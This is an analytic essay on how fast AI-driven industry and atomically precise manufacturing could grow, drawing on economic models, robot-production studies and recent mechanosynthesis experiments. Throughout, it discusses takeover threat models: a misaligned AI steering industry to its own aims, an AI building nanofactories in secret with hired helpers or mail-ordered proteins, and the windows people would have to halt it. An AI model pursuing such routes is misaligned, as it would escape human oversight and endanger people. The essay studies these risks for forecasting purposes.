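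Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them from moment to moment, and the AI could also reorganise the plant. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that moving office workers into manual jobs would double output again. They round the combined effect to a tenfold increase. This is probably too high. The first two gains overlap, because the most productive firms are partly those that already have the most productive workers, and the office workers would need machines to work with. People would still do all the physical work at this stage, so they could halt production by refusing to work.

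In the second stage, robots directed by AI replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of factories to copy itself, with some factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They don't expect any single robot to be able to do this.

The third stage is nanotechnology, if that proves possible. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast its very small machines might multiply. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they have low closure. A fruit fly, for example, eats sugar that plants have made from air and sunlight instead of making its own.

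Growth could speed up well before the third stage, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar lack trustworthy data for robots, so they use figures from other industries and estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. There would be about 500 times as many robots after five and a quarter years, whereas reaching that number at a constant rate would take nine years.

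### Where the estimate of one year comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting speed of the second stage in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

Davidson and Hadshar first compare the value of factories with the value of what factories produce. If a billion dollars' worth of factories adds a billion dollars of value a year, and all of that output is new factories, the stock doubles in a year. US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (Davidson and Hadshar give these figures in billions, but that can't be right, because the total value of private plant and equipment in the United States is about $27 trillion.) About half the cost of production is human labour, which robots would have to replace, but the factories could run day and night. Davidson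 and Hadshar think these effects roughly cancel out, and that superhuman management would make the factories two to four times as productive. This brings the doubling time down to a year or less.

The comparison counts a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools, though only machine tools help build the next factory. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on, which would have to grow too.

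The second estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

However, today's price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover the whole cost of new factories. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.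 They arrive at about a year again, but trust this method less than the first.

Davidson and Hadshar are right to trust this method less. A robot's work is worth $240,000 only while labour is scarce, and it would be worth much less if robots were abundant. The result also depends heavily on the assumed price of a robot. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses $30,000 and finds that a robot pays for itself in six weeks. The two methods agree on one year mainly because of large and uncertain adjustments, and at one point Davidson and Hadshar describe the initial doubling time as "a few years".

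### Binder's calculation from US industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) covers the whole economy, so it doesn't leave out mines and power stations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one holds. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into building more machines.

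The calculation looks for a state of balanced growth, in which every industry grows at the same rate and the economy makes exactly what it needs to keep growing:

x = Ax + δKx + gKx

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output, in dollars.
- A is a table of the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- K is a table of the buildings and equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output.
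- δ (delta) is the share of buildings and equipment that wears out each year. The full calculation uses a different rate for each type.
- g is the growth rate.

On the right-hand side, Ax is what industry uses up, δKx replaces what wears out, and gKx is new buildings and equipment. The solution gives the fastest growth rate the economy could sustain and the mix of industries that rate would require.

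The arithmetic is easier to follow in an imaginary economy with only one industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of goods (a = 0.5) and requires 65 cents' worth of buildings and equipment (k = 0.65), of which 8 per cent wears out each year (δ = 0.08). Replacing what wears out costs about 5 cents, which leaves about 45 cents for expansion. Dividing 0.45 by 0.65 gives a growth rate (g) of about 0.69 a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, so output doubles in almost exactly a year. If the industry needed twice the buildings and equipment for the same output, doubling would take about 2.3 years.

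Real economies grow far more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. If robots could do the work, factories could also produce their own workforce. Such an industry could keep doubling without new ideas, so Binder's calculation includes no research. Growth in AI software, by contrast, needs a steady supply of new ideas, which may get harder to find.

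Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the results in more detail, using 398 of the industries plus two more for robots and data centres. The table starts with free labour and equipment that stops only for maintenance, then adds one complication at a time.

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
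| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a shift away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The same method gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for the 16 industrial countries with usable data, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

Scarce minerals would slow growth only a little, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a tighter limit, since a stock of buildings and machines four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran entirely on nuclear power, or on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, would double in size in about a year and a half.

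### What the calculation assumes

Binder's largest assumption is that AI can already do all the physical work. The calculation also fixes the cost of robots and computing, using $30,000 per robot body and a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. In the August article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much. The effect appears larger in the technical series, where such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if equipment is used as intensively as it is today.

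Industry-wide averages can also hide a shortage. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter argued that production of the most advanced chips might limit overall growth, because chipmaking is extremely complicated and its equipment takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that producers could offset long waits by expanding early, but conceded that the data might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The objection is strongest for the first few doublings, before the extra chip plants are built.

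Another commenter argued that if people stayed in control, production would grow only as fast as they wanted more goods. This is a good reason to doubt that a peaceful economy would double every year for long. The argument is weaker if countries are competing for military power, since at that rate a two-year lead would give one country four times its rival's production. It also doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that directed industry towards its own aims, because the AI would not need customers.

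Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Factories built for robots wouldn't need canteens, car parks or heating for workers. The third part of the series calculates how much faster growth could be if producers adapted their methods to cheap robot labour. Within a few doublings, AI would probably also invent better methods.

However, the current economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of US output but would make up about 17 per cent in an economy growing at full speed. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates how long the change would take if consumption never fell below its present level. Energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take about four years to double. If half of output went into expansion and new capital took six months to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3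 years and the second another 2.3. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the boom than before, because investors would compete for every available worker.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right. The calculation is good evidence that the weight of steel, concrete and machinery needed for growth would not rule out a doubling time of one or two years. It can't show whether or when AI will be able to run the machines.

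### How many robots could people build first?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, starts from the existing robot industry. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025.

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. If that continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. But Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Most of these robots can do little useful work.

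Thousands of factories use robotic arms, but the number of arms doubles only about every eight years. Robots have long helped to make robots. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC announced in 1980, in which robots would build other robots under about 100 human supervisors. Freitas and Zachary hoped that cheaper robots would lead to more automation and still cheaper robots. Four decades of slow growth since then suggest that this feedback is weak as long as people make most of the parts, build the factories and do the work that robots can't.

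Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, creating enormous demand for them. They assume ordinary engineers and workers would expand production, and they largely leave out robots that build robots.

Building new factories would cause the first delay. A robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and usually two years or more in the West, though manufacturers could convert an American car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would have to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would have to run them.

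The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, six of these are of the planetary type. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them were used for that purpose. That is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids. Robots with more dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers. Manufacturers can expand production because reducers don't require the cleanliness or extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

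Wartime production offers another comparison for robots. US fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber production sped up even more, from almost no growth to a factor of about 4.65 a year, while the yearly growth factor for Soviet tank production rose only from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, wartime growth factors were 1.4 to 2.2 times the prewar ones. Even with huge government spending, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

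Combining these limits, Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. In Binder's model, a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, so 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work today.

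These figures are compatible with Binder's because the two studies cover different periods. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots people could make during the first three years, mostly with existing suppliers, when output depends on gears and factory sites. Binder's yearly doubling applies after robots have taken over the work and the economy has shifted towards making machinery. Growth then depends on how quickly industry as a whole can reproduce itself. Binder's model of the transition has about 20 million robots in use by the fourth year, which roughly fits the higher Epoch figures.

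The first years of an industrial explosion would probably be visible and need a great deal of human labour, even if growth later became very fast. People would have several years to limit it, provided they recognised what was happening and were willing to give up the profits.

### How well can AI control robots?

Both studies describe what could happen after robots become capable, so a forecast also needs evidence about what robots can do now.

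Binder notes that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes after being trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Large language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. These examples show that AI can handle some varied physical tasks, but they don't show how often it fails at them.

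Long jobs require high reliability at each step. If a robot succeeded at each step of a 20-step assembly 96 per cent of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish only 44 per cent of its assemblies. A robot that noticed errors and tried again would do much better.

Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because those jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning. Suitable hardware has long existed. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and some amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch. On this view, robots have lacked a good enough controller, not adequate hands. Language models now run robot arms and fly drones, which lends this view some support because their developers built them mainly to work with text.

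The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, disagrees in the 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which people rely on to tell whether an object is slipping or a screw has caught its thread. Companies train humanoid robots largely on videos of people at work, which don't record what the hands feel. AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings and pictures, but there is no comparable collection of touch data. Brooks therefore expects that more video won't make robots dexterous.

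The amputee's hook only partly answers Brooks, because its user has a lifetime of experience in handling things and can feel some of the load through the cable and harness. The laundry-folding robots don't settle the matter either, because simple grippers can fold a shirt, while threading a cable through a machine or replacing a worn bearing takes more dexterity. But manufacturers can redesign products and tools so that robots need less dexterity, for example by fixing a screwdriver to a robot's arm. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger for repairs and other irregular work than for production lines designed around robots.

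Binder also replies that a few tasks that robots can't do would not prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. In practice, labour might run short sooner, because a former cashier can't quickly learn to maintain chipmaking equipment. But even if Binder is right about growth, an industry 20 times the size of today's would still need people for one task in 20, and it would stop if they refused to work.

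## Could machines be built atom by atom, and how soon with superhuman AI?

Even on favourable assumptions, an industry of steel and robots would take about a year to double, while the nanofactory described in *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book on atomically precise manufacturing, is meant to double in under three hours. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, lists this among the book's targets, along with devices that each carry out more than a million operations a second and a factory that assembles a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

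The speed would come from small size. A robot arm a metre long might make one movement a second. An arm a millionth as long, moving its hand at the same speed, has a millionth as far to go, so it can make a million movements a second. Drexler argues that output per kilogram of machinery also rises a millionfold.

Rough arithmetic shows why this would matter for control. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each device performed a million operations per second and placed two atoms per operation, making a kilogram in 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) would take about 2.5 quadrillion devices. Nobody could build that many one at a time. But if one device could copy itself, and the number doubled every 10,000 seconds, there would be enough after about six days. People would then have days to react, rather than the years they would have if the AI relied on robot factories.

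### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's proposal depends on mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen site. Inside a nanofactory, conveyors would carry molecules to the smallest devices, which would join them under computer control. Larger devices would assemble these parts into bigger ones, until the product was big enough to pick up.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, raised two objections to machines that build things atom by atom in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. He argued that an atom's bonds depend on the exact position of all the atoms around it, so a machine placing one atom would have to control its neighbours too, with a manipulator for each. The manipulators' fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and they wouldn't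 all fit into a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, is that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and often wouldn't come off in the right spot.

Drexler replied in an open letter that no proposed assembler had such fingers. His devices would hold whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping each atom separately. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letter and the exchange that followed.

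Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that they work only in water, and so can't build anything that is unstable in water, such as steel, copper or crystals of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would replace the water and random motion of a cell, bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

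Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim about water. Drexler probably had the stronger case, because Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a machine Drexler hadn't proposed, and manufacturers already grow silicon crystals and diamond films without water. The objection about the short list was better, because only experiments could show how long the list was.

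The US National Research Council reached much the same view in 2006, in a review of the government's nanotechnology programme requested by Congress. The review's chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) covers whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't consider them a reliable guide to what molecular-scale factories could do. The committee wrote that the factories' error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments.

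### Pressing two carbon atoms onto silicon

The most relevant experiments since then come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund it. Its researchers include Robert Freitas, who helped write the NASA study of self-copying factories on the Moon, and Ralph Merkle, who started the Nanofactory Collaboration with Freitas in the early 2000s.

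CBN's method reverses an older one. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip across a surface, close enough for a tiny electric current to jump the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so a computer can turn it into a picture of individual atoms. Researchers have used such tips to move atoms since 1990, when IBM's scientists spelled the company's name in xenon atoms. But they rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, which makes it hard to repeat a chemical reaction there.

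Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, swapped the roles of the probe and the surface. They heated the probe to 1,200 °C to give it a flat end of crystalline silicon, tens of nanometres across, and scattered tall molecules on the surface below. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The end of the probe is the workpiece, and each molecule is both the tool that works on it and the means of imaging it. The operator changes tools by moving the probe over another molecule.

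The tool molecule has a rigid carbon cage containing one germanium atom. Three legs fasten the cage to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms points up from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair so that it doesn't react too early.

In the first test, Barrera and colleagues used the molecule to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. Their calculations show that pressing the molecule and silicon together can replace heat. At a larger separation, a hydrogen atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to move from the silicon to the carbon, and it has far too little thermal energy to do so at a few degrees above absolute zero. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the atom moves across.

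Adding atoms is harder than removing them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did it in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, published in May. They worked in a vacuum at 4 K (−269 °C), and each placement went like this:

1. Hydrogen covers the silicon and keeps it from reacting. The operator removes two hydrogen atoms with pulses of voltage, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
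2. Away from that site, a higher voltage knocks the iodine cap off a tool molecule and exposes the reactive carbon pair.
3. The operator lines up the carbon pair with the middle of the prepared site and sets the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force drives what follows.
4. The probe approaches the molecule and retreats, then approaches again 0.05 nanometres closer, with a new image after each attempt.
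5. Eventually the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the probe pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium snaps and the pair stays behind on the silicon. Its free end then swings over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
6. The operator moves the probe to a fresh molecule and takes a picture of the result.

Cowie and colleagues identify each product without seeing its bonds directly. They compare its image with simulations, check for the expected change in the tool, and rule out other arrangements.

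They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also pressed new pairs onto pairs already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. The chains matter more than the X, because a machine can't grow beyond a single layer unless new atoms can attach to earlier ones.

In a companion study published in June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used silicon without the hydrogen covering. On this bare surface, the same tool left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They therefore designed another tool to remove silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K (−196 °C).

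| Operation | Source | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 | 84% |
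| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove one silicon atom with the new tool | Blue and colleagues | 163 of 163 | 100% |

These results refute Smalley's most general claims. Simple up-and-down motion in a vacuum can produce the intended reaction most of the time, without water, anything like an enzyme, or extra fingers to hold the neighbouring atoms. The "sticky" bond between tool and cargo breaks when it should. The list of reliable reactions has started to grow but is still very short.

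### From 18 atoms to a factory

A machine part would need far more than nine placements. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is 0.93^100, or about one in 1,400. A part with 10,000 atoms would take 5,000 placements of two atoms each. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 7,000 for an even chance of getting them all right.

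The steps also get harder near structures that have already been built. On hydrogen-covered silicon, the lowest success rate, 84 per cent, is for extending a carbon pair beside an existing chain. The same wrong structure appeared repeatedly in those attempts, and Cowie and colleagues suggest that the new carbon may have bonded to the neighbouring chain, or that the growing chain may have fused with it. A dense three-dimensional part would have many more places where such unwanted bonds could form.

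Silicon removal succeeded in all 163 attempts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly would be 13 per cent. The 163 successes also include some removals that knocked loose a second silicon atom and left it on the surface.

If a repair step fixed nine out of ten failures, a 93 per cent success rate per step would become 99.3 per cent, and the chance of 100 correct steps would rise from 0.07 per cent to about 50 per cent. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards repair by picking up some of those loose silicon atoms with another tool molecule. A misplaced carbon atom may be harder to remove, because the bonds that make a finished pattern last for weeks would also hold a mistake in place.

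The gap in speed is much bigger. Each placement involves repeated approaches with an image after every one, so a minute per placement is a generous assumption. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide, about the size of a bacterium, contains some 176 billion atoms. Placing them two at a time at that rate would take about 167,000 years. A device performing Drexler's million operations a second would finish in about a day, but it couldn't take an image after each step, so it would need far more reliable reactions or a much faster way of detecting errors.

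Each tool molecule is also used only once. After it releases its pair of carbon atoms, the operator moves on to a fresh one made by ordinary chemistry. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second, or keep replacing them.

None of CBN's patterns has moving parts. The blogger bhauth argues in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023) that very small machinery would fail because of problems that large machinery doesn't have. At that scale, surfaces attract each other much more strongly relative to their size, so the parts would clump together without a liquid between them. Sliding parts would wear out. A vacuum would leak whenever the machine took in material, and restoring it would take a lot of energy. bhauth also argues that a rigid arm couldn't detect whether a reaction had happened.

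CBN's microscope detects when a reaction has happened from a jump in height and a change in the image, but it is a large instrument, and nobody has shown how to do this with a device the size of a molecule. Some of bhauth's other points depend on what the machine is for. A microscopic robot that fed itself in the open and competed with bacteria would face all of them. A desktop factory could avoid some of them by sitting inside an ordinary vacuum chamber while people or robots supplied purified chemicals and electricity. One commenter on the post similarly replied that biology could do the fast multiplying while dry machines made products that biology can't. Designers would still need to deal with the clumping and the wear.

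Finally, a nanofactory would have to copy itself, but today's equipment can make almost none of its own parts. CBN's molecules make no parts for the microscope, vacuum chamber, liquid-helium cooling or control computers. Until that changes, mechanosynthesis depends on human industry even more than a robot factory does.

### What the sceptics of 2023 got right

Three years before these results, sceptics could say that no one had managed even the first step. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures and run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but its publications were nearly all theory and simulation. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed, wrongly, that the technology would arrive by 2010. A sceptical estimate in 2023 was that it would take at least 60 more years at the current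 pace of research, if it came at all.

The new experiments answer some of the sceptics' objections. In 2023 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had worked with the Collaboration, said that nobody had yet built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Researchers mostly pushed atoms across a surface, because routinely picking one up and putting it down was much harder. CBN has now done this hundreds of times, and its four-atom chains are a small step towards building in three dimensions. Sceptics also doubted that a tool could release its carbon without pulling it away again, but the experiments show that it can on a prepared site.

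Moriarty's group began trying to work on diamond in 2008 but got only a few blurred images in ten months, partly because a damaged tip is difficult to restore on such a hard material. The group had more success after switching to silicon. CBN also works on silicon, so its results don't show that anyone can build with diamond, the material in many of the most ambitious designs. Barrera and colleagues expect their way of preparing probes to work for other semiconductors, but they have not yet shown that it does.

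Crowding also remains a problem. In simulations for the Collaboration, two reactive tools could fuse if they met, or one could pull hydrogen off the other. CBN avoids this by spacing its molecules out and uncapping them one at a time, but nobody could run quadrillions of tools that way. A nanofactory would need active tools side by side that touched only their targets. Hydrogen already causes some failures. In nine of Cowie and colleagues' 351 attempts, the tool picked up a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon.

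The 60-year estimate now looks weaker, mainly because it assumed slower research than one well-funded company has since achieved, but the remaining steps could still take decades. Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists in the mid-2010s. The two most optimistic, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, thought a dangerous or transformative form of the technology might be possible within ten years, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The others expected it to take longer. Drexler and two of the others favoured starting with soft, biological molecules, while Moriarty preferred scanning probes, which CBN has used to make its progress.

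### Could a superintelligence do it in weeks?

All these estimates assume human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would think so much faster and better that decades of human work might take it only weeks. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human one would do almost two centuries of thinking in a week. They accept that it would still need some physical experiments, but expect it to choose them well and learn far more from each.

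*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, an essay from 2023, argues that an AI could not design nanomachines that work the first time. An engineer can do this with a circuit board because other people have already tested every chip on it, but nanomachines have no such tested parts. An AI could not simulate them exactly from the laws of physics, because the calculations become impossibly large for anything much bigger than a small molecule. It would have to make prototypes, find out how they failed and try again. The essay concludes that people could delay the technology for years if they chose to, because the AI would need their best laboratories.

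Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the essay that the same reasoning would have failed badly in 2008. People said then that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds, which depends on thousands of weak, delicately balanced forces. AlphaFold 2, a program far short of superintelligence, has since learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. A designer of nanomachines would have an easier task in one respect, because it could choose only molecules whose behaviour was easy to predict.

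AlphaFold is a good reason not to call a problem impossible, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could manage without experiments. It learned from a huge number of protein structures that scientists had measured over decades, and those proteins are all made of the same few building blocks, as the essay points out. Mechanosynthesis has nothing comparable, and the attempts in the table above total just 739.

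Another commenter argued that human researchers depend on constant experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes. A more careful mind, in this view, could combine many weak clues from existing data. It could simulate only the basic components in detail and treat larger assemblies more simply, as chip designers do with transistors. It could also add safety margins and pursue several designs at once, so that no single gap in its knowledge would make the project fail. Engineers built sound bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. But Drexler, whom the commenter quotes on this, also notes that engineers still find the strength of a particular steel by pulling on a sample until it breaks.

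Both sides expect the work to require some thinking and some experiments, but they disagree about how many rounds of experiments must happen one after another and how long each round must take. Suppose, for illustration, that people would need 500 rounds, each with a week of thought and two weeks in the laboratory.

| What AI changes | Rounds | Thinking per round | Lab work per round | Total time |
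|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 29 years |
| Thinking becomes almost instant | 500 | almost none | 2 weeks | 19 years |
| It also needs a tenth as many rounds | 50 | almost none | 2 weeks | 2 years |
| Lab work also takes only a day | 50 | almost none | 1 day | 7 weeks |

Fast thinking alone saves only a third of the time. To cut the work from decades to weeks, an AI would also have to learn much more from each round of experiments and have laboratories that worked much faster than today's. Running thousands of experiments at once would help only where they don't depend on each other's results.

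CBN's work offers some evidence about how much trial and error theory can save. Blue and colleagues reasoned that if they replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, the stronger bond would hold and the silicon would come away instead. They made the new molecule, and it worked in every attempt, whereas the old one had worked only about half the time. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, because they had chosen a case that was easy to predict.

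The original tool, however, shows that comparing bond strengths can give the wrong prediction. When the tool pulls away, either the carbon–germanium bond or the carbon–silicon bond has to break. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively, so if anything the carbon–silicon bond should break and the carbon should leave with the tool. In practice, the carbon stays on the silicon 93 per cent of the time, and their fuller simulation does show how this can happen. Simulations of an earlier germanium tool disagreed even more sharply. In one set, the tool failed to leave its carbon four times out of five, while a later study found that it succeeded every time.

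A superintelligence would calculate better than this and could avoid close calls like that one. But it would need a predictable reaction for every operation in the factory, so Smalley's short list matters again. If clear-cut reactions are plentiful, a good designer could skip most of the trials, but someone would still have to test any essential operation that is always a close call.

Laboratory time is probably easier to reduce. The reactions finish almost at once, and the delays come from people and equipment. Barrera and colleagues heat a new silicon sample for several hours to drive off gases, then clean it at 1,200 °C, let it cool and deposit the molecules. Chemists also have to synthesise each new tool. Robots could do much of this work around the clock. Progress might also speed up once the first simple nanomachines worked, because they could run experiments faster than any microscope.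 But someone would first have to build the automated laboratories, which would take months or years.

An AI working in secret would have a harder time. With a few hired helpers, it might get a handful of experiments a week. With a government or a large company behind it, it could have thousands of microscopes, but then many people would know about the project. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the microscopes by starting with proteins ordered by mail. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a close observer of the field was very unlikely to be surprised, unless someone ran a secret crash programme. But they were thinking of human researchers, and a project that took seven weeks would leave observers little time to notice it.

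Even a superintelligence looks very unlikely to build a nanofactory within weeks, starting from today's laboratories. Building one in a few years seems possible if such a machine can work at all and the AI has willing helpers and plenty of equipment. The uncertainty about whether a nanofactory can work matters at least as much as the uncertainty about speed, and more intelligence wouldn't help if it can't.

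### Evidence that would decide between them

The dispute is easier to test than most arguments about superintelligence. Researchers could ask an AI to predict the outcomes of mechanosynthetic reactions that nobody has tried, record the predictions and then run the experiments. Reactions that could easily go either way would be the most informative. If AI systems predicted those correctly with little data from similar reactions, Yudkowsky and Soares's case would be much stronger. The essay's case would be much stronger if the systems did well only on reactions close to ones in their training data.

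Laboratories could also record how many designs fail before each new tool works. Blue and colleagues' silicon remover is a single success, which could be luck. The number of rounds in the table would have to be much lower if ten new tools in a row worked on the first or second attempt, but it would have to stay high if each new reaction took months of unexpected trouble, as diamond did for Moriarty's group.

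Some milestones would matter whoever reached them. A run of 100 correct placements, with repairs, would show that errors need not accumulate. A part that turned or slid for millions of cycles without sticking would answer bhauth's most serious objection. The most important milestone would be a tool made by mechanosynthesis that could also perform it, since that would be the first real increase in closure. Anyone watching for danger could also track how long automated laboratories take to finish a round of experiments, which could fall from weeks to a day before anyone built a nanomachine.

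## Could living cells serve as the factory?

Drexler's nanofactory is meant to copy itself in under three hours. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can do so in about 20 minutes when warm and well fed. Several writers therefore expect an AI seeking fast-multiplying production to start with biology, where self-copying has already evolved. To use cells as a factory, an AI would have to design useful molecules, get cells to make them, and get cells to build things that are not alive, such as motors or computer chips. AI has become good at designing molecules, but nobody has come close to getting cells to build a motor.

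### Why start with cells?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living things already show a microscopic, self-copying factory is possible, since algae copy themselves and ribosomes build proteins to order. Cells also contain moving machinery. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second, and ATP synthase, in which a flow of protons turns a rotor much as water turns a mill wheel.

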